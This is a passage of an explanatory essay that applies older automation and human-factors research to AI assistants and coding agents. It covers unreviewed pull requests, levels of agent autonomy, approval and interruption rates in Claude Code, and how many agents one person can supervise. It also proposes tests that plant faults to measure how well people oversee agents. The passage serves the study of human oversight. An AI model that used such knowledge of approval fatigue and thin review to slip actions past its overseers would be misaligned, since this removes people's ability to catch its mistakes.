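Human reviewers commented on more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The company relied on AI reviewers to fill the gap, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers weren't especially likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix within two weeks. These measures would miss a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year, or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

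Interruptions have changed more, because an agent can work in the background and doesn't have to offer suggestions while someone is typing. It interrupts by asking for permission, or by finishing when the developer is busy with something else. Some of METR's developers worked on unrelated tasks while they waited for agents, which made it hard to report how long each task had taken. Neither METR nor He measured how this switching affected the developers' work.

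The evidence only partly supports the idea that AI makes hard tasks harder. At He's company, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. AI may help less with old, complicated code, but these results don't show that it makes such code harder to work on. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests as a whole, which is evidence against the idea that AI helps only with routine work.

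### Six assumptions behind the older research

An autopilot has a fixed function, so its designers can decide in advance what it should do and test it with pilots. An AI assistant accepts almost any request, and its users decide what to delegate each time. Simkute and colleagues recommend dividing tasks clearly between the user and the AI. This is sensible for a code-completion tool, but nobody can list every task that users might give a general-purpose assistant.

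The research on adaptable automation is more useful here because it covers whether people choose well. Being free to choose doesn't help people much if they misjudge when the machine saves them time. In METR's first trial, developers could use AI as much or as little as they liked on the tasks that allowed it. They predicted that it would save 24% of their time, and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20%.

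Much of the older research also assumes a measurable process. Signal detection theory and SAGAT both need a known right answer, such as whether a valve is open. Programmers can test some of what an assistant writes, but there may be no agreed answer to compare with a legal argument or a safety analysis.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers engineers who must list the ways a robot could hurt someone. If an AI system writes the first draft, the engineers may adopt its categories and spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones. They may also doubt their own judgement about a hazard it left out. The paper offers a theory and some estimates rather than an experiment, but a simple calculation shows when the order of work would matter.

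Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and the AI system finds 50%. If they work separately, and the engineer is as good at finding the hazards the system missed as any others, together they find

50% + 0.7 × 50% = 85%

If the AI's draft lists half the hazards and the engineer then finds only 30% of the rest, the total is 65%, which is worse than the 70% the engineer would find alone. The draft helps only if the engineer finds more than 40% of the hazards it missed. It is therefore safer for the engineer to write a list first and then ask the AI what is missing. The flight-planning experiment, in which an early suggestion led some pilots to a poor route, gives some support for this advice.

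Airlines and nuclear plants can also require training, whereas anyone can open an AI assistant without it. Simkute and colleagues describe novice programmers who accepted a suggestion, spent time changing it, deleted it and then did the same with the next one. Regular users get a lot of practice with the tool. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, average 20 hours a week with it. But practice with an agent doesn't necessarily teach people to judge its work, as the trial of programmers learning a new library suggested.

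He et al. found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers in the gain in code submitted, and managers gained the most, about 86%. This doesn't show whether a junior engineer, or a manager who rarely programs, catches the AI's mistakes as often as a senior engineer does. Bainbridge's case for investing in training still seems right, but these studies didn't test training in how to check AI output.

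The findings about taking over within seconds transfer least well to AI assistants. Someone reading an assistant's answer can usually stop, look something up or ask a colleague. Bainbridge thought people solved problems well when they had time, so this should be an advantage, but only if people use the time. The reviewers at He's company didn't have to act within seconds, but their queue was growing. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The research on workload therefore applies even when people don't have to take over within seconds.

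Operators can often see that automation has failed, because an alarm sounds or the aircraft leaves its path, but a wrong paragraph from an AI assistant may look just like a right one. The most relevant older finding is that wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. The first-failure effect may be weaker with AI assistants than with an autopilot that has never failed, because their users see plenty of mistakes. METR's developers, for example, accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. But users learn mainly about the kinds of mistakes that are easy to notice. Simkute and colleagues cite research on subtle bugs in AI-written code that a human programmer would be unlikely to introduce.

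An autopilot behaves much the same for years, but an AI assistant may change every few months. Anthropic released three major models in less than six months during the study by He, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the new models from those of growing use. A user's idea of what an assistant gets wrong may therefore be out of date, and so may a researcher's, as METR found. An assistant can also give different answers to the same question.

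The older work on mental models gives good reason to expect problems after an AI assistant is updated, and Endsley recommends repeating training and joint tests of people and AI. But none of these studies measured whether people make more mistakes after an update. An employer could test this by planting the same errors in a sample of work before and after an update and comparing how many of them people catch.

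### Is the cockpit the right comparison?

Simkute and colleagues think AI developers are repeating mistakes made with earlier automation, and He's company is a good example. It set a target for output but none for review, although automation researchers had long warned that people would have more to check. He and colleagues now recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, steps that would have been easier to take at the start.

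But the comparison with cockpits can also mislead. People using an AI assistant can delete a bad draft or reverse a change to a program, whereas a pilot can't undo a crash. Users can also ask the assistant for its reasons or have a second system check its work. If they checked every answer as carefully as a pilot checks the instruments on final approach, they could easily spend more time checking than they would lose to the mistakes.

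A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *t*

where *p* is the probability of an error, *d* is the probability that the check catches it, *L* is the time the error would cost later and *t* is the time the check takes. Suppose one answer in 50 contains an error and a five-minute check catches 80% of them. If an error would take an hour to fix later, the check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 60, or about one minute on average, so it isn't worth five. If the error would take ten hours to fix, the check saves almost ten minutes and is worth it.

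Which side of the argument is right therefore depends largely on what people do with the AI's answer. Cockpit automation is a poor guide to using AI to draft an email but a better guide to using it to choose a drug dose, where a mistake can do permanent harm. The equation also depends on people knowing roughly how often the AI is wrong and how good they are at noticing, and much of the older research is about how badly people judge both.

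### Levels of autonomy for agents

AI agents are closer to what the older research studied, because directing an agent while it edits dozens of files and runs programs is a form of supervisory control. Endsley also considers a system more automated when it carries out longer sequences of tasks, and expects people to become less aware of critical information as automation takes on more work and becomes more reliable.

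Researchers have again proposed levels. Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines them by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels to decide how strictly a company should control its agents:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on the user's commands |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works together with the user |
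| 3 | Consultant | Takes the lead, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but asks for approval in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | Acts with full autonomy while the user monitors |

A scale that starts from the user's role improves on one that describes only the machine, because it makes clear what the person has to be able to do. At level 2, for example, Feng and colleagues say that the user must be able to take control at any point and that both sides need a shared view of progress. But different scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows that a "consultant" is the user in Feng and colleagues' scale and the AI in another, so two companies could use the word for opposite roles.

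A single number for the level of automation also hides several choices. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) still uses five levels, which it relates to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but bases them on separate questions. These questions include who starts a task, who divides it into parts, who carries it out and who may change the way the person and the AI work together. For instance, an agent might write all the code but never start a task by itself.

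Like the older scales, these levels describe a system's design but don't show that people supervise systems at one level better than at another. A user can also move the same product between levels by changing a setting.

### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how people use these settings. By default, users of Claude Code have to approve each action, but they can let it approve its actions automatically. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.)

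Together, the two trends look more like a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in than like the growing complacency that the first figure alone might suggest. Users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused. The experienced users may also differ from those who gave up early. Nobody checked whether users interrupted at the right moments, so the data can't show which way of supervising catches more mistakes.

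Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests for permission. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for level 4, but a high approval rate doesn't show that the approvals are meaningless. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requested actions are harmful. A careful user who rejects all 5 along with 65 harmless ones would have the same 93% approval rate as a careless user who approves all 5 and rejects 70 harmless ones.

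To tell them apart, a company would have to plant harmful requests in a safe test environment and count how many of those requests users reject. It could also reduce false alarms by asking users to approve only consequential actions, but then someone has to recognise those actions in advance, which Feng and colleagues also list as unsolved.

### One person and several agents

When an agent works alone for longer, its user has time to start another one. The longest turns in Anthropic's data, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn was only about 45 seconds, so most people were not yet leaving an agent alone for long.

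A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how many agents one person can keep busy. If an agent works alone for *n* minutes and then needs *r* minutes of attention, the limit is

1 + *n* / *r*

If each run lasts 45 minutes and needs 10 minutes of review, this gives 5.5, so the limit is five agents. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the limit falls to three. With typical 45-second turns and 30 seconds to read and answer each one, the limit is two.

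Even these numbers are optimistic. They hold only if the agents finish at convenient intervals, but in practice two may need attention at once. Switching between agents also takes time, because the user has to remember what each one was doing. With five agents and 10-minute reviews, the user would be reviewing for 50 of every 55 minutes and could hardly watch the agents still running. Yet experienced Claude Code users seem to supervise partly by watching and interrupting.

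The agents may also make the same mistake. Five agents that run on the same model and follow the same unclear instruction could all misunderstand it, much as an earthquake could affect all twelve of NuScale's reactors at once. A shared mistake might be harder to spot, because the agents would appear to confirm each other's answers.

The studies by METR, Anthropic and He can't show how many agents a person can supervise well, because none of them deliberately varied the number. An employer could randomly assign developers one, three or six agents and plant the same faults in each agent's work. The share of faults the developers caught would be a better guide to how well they supervised than the amount of code they produced.
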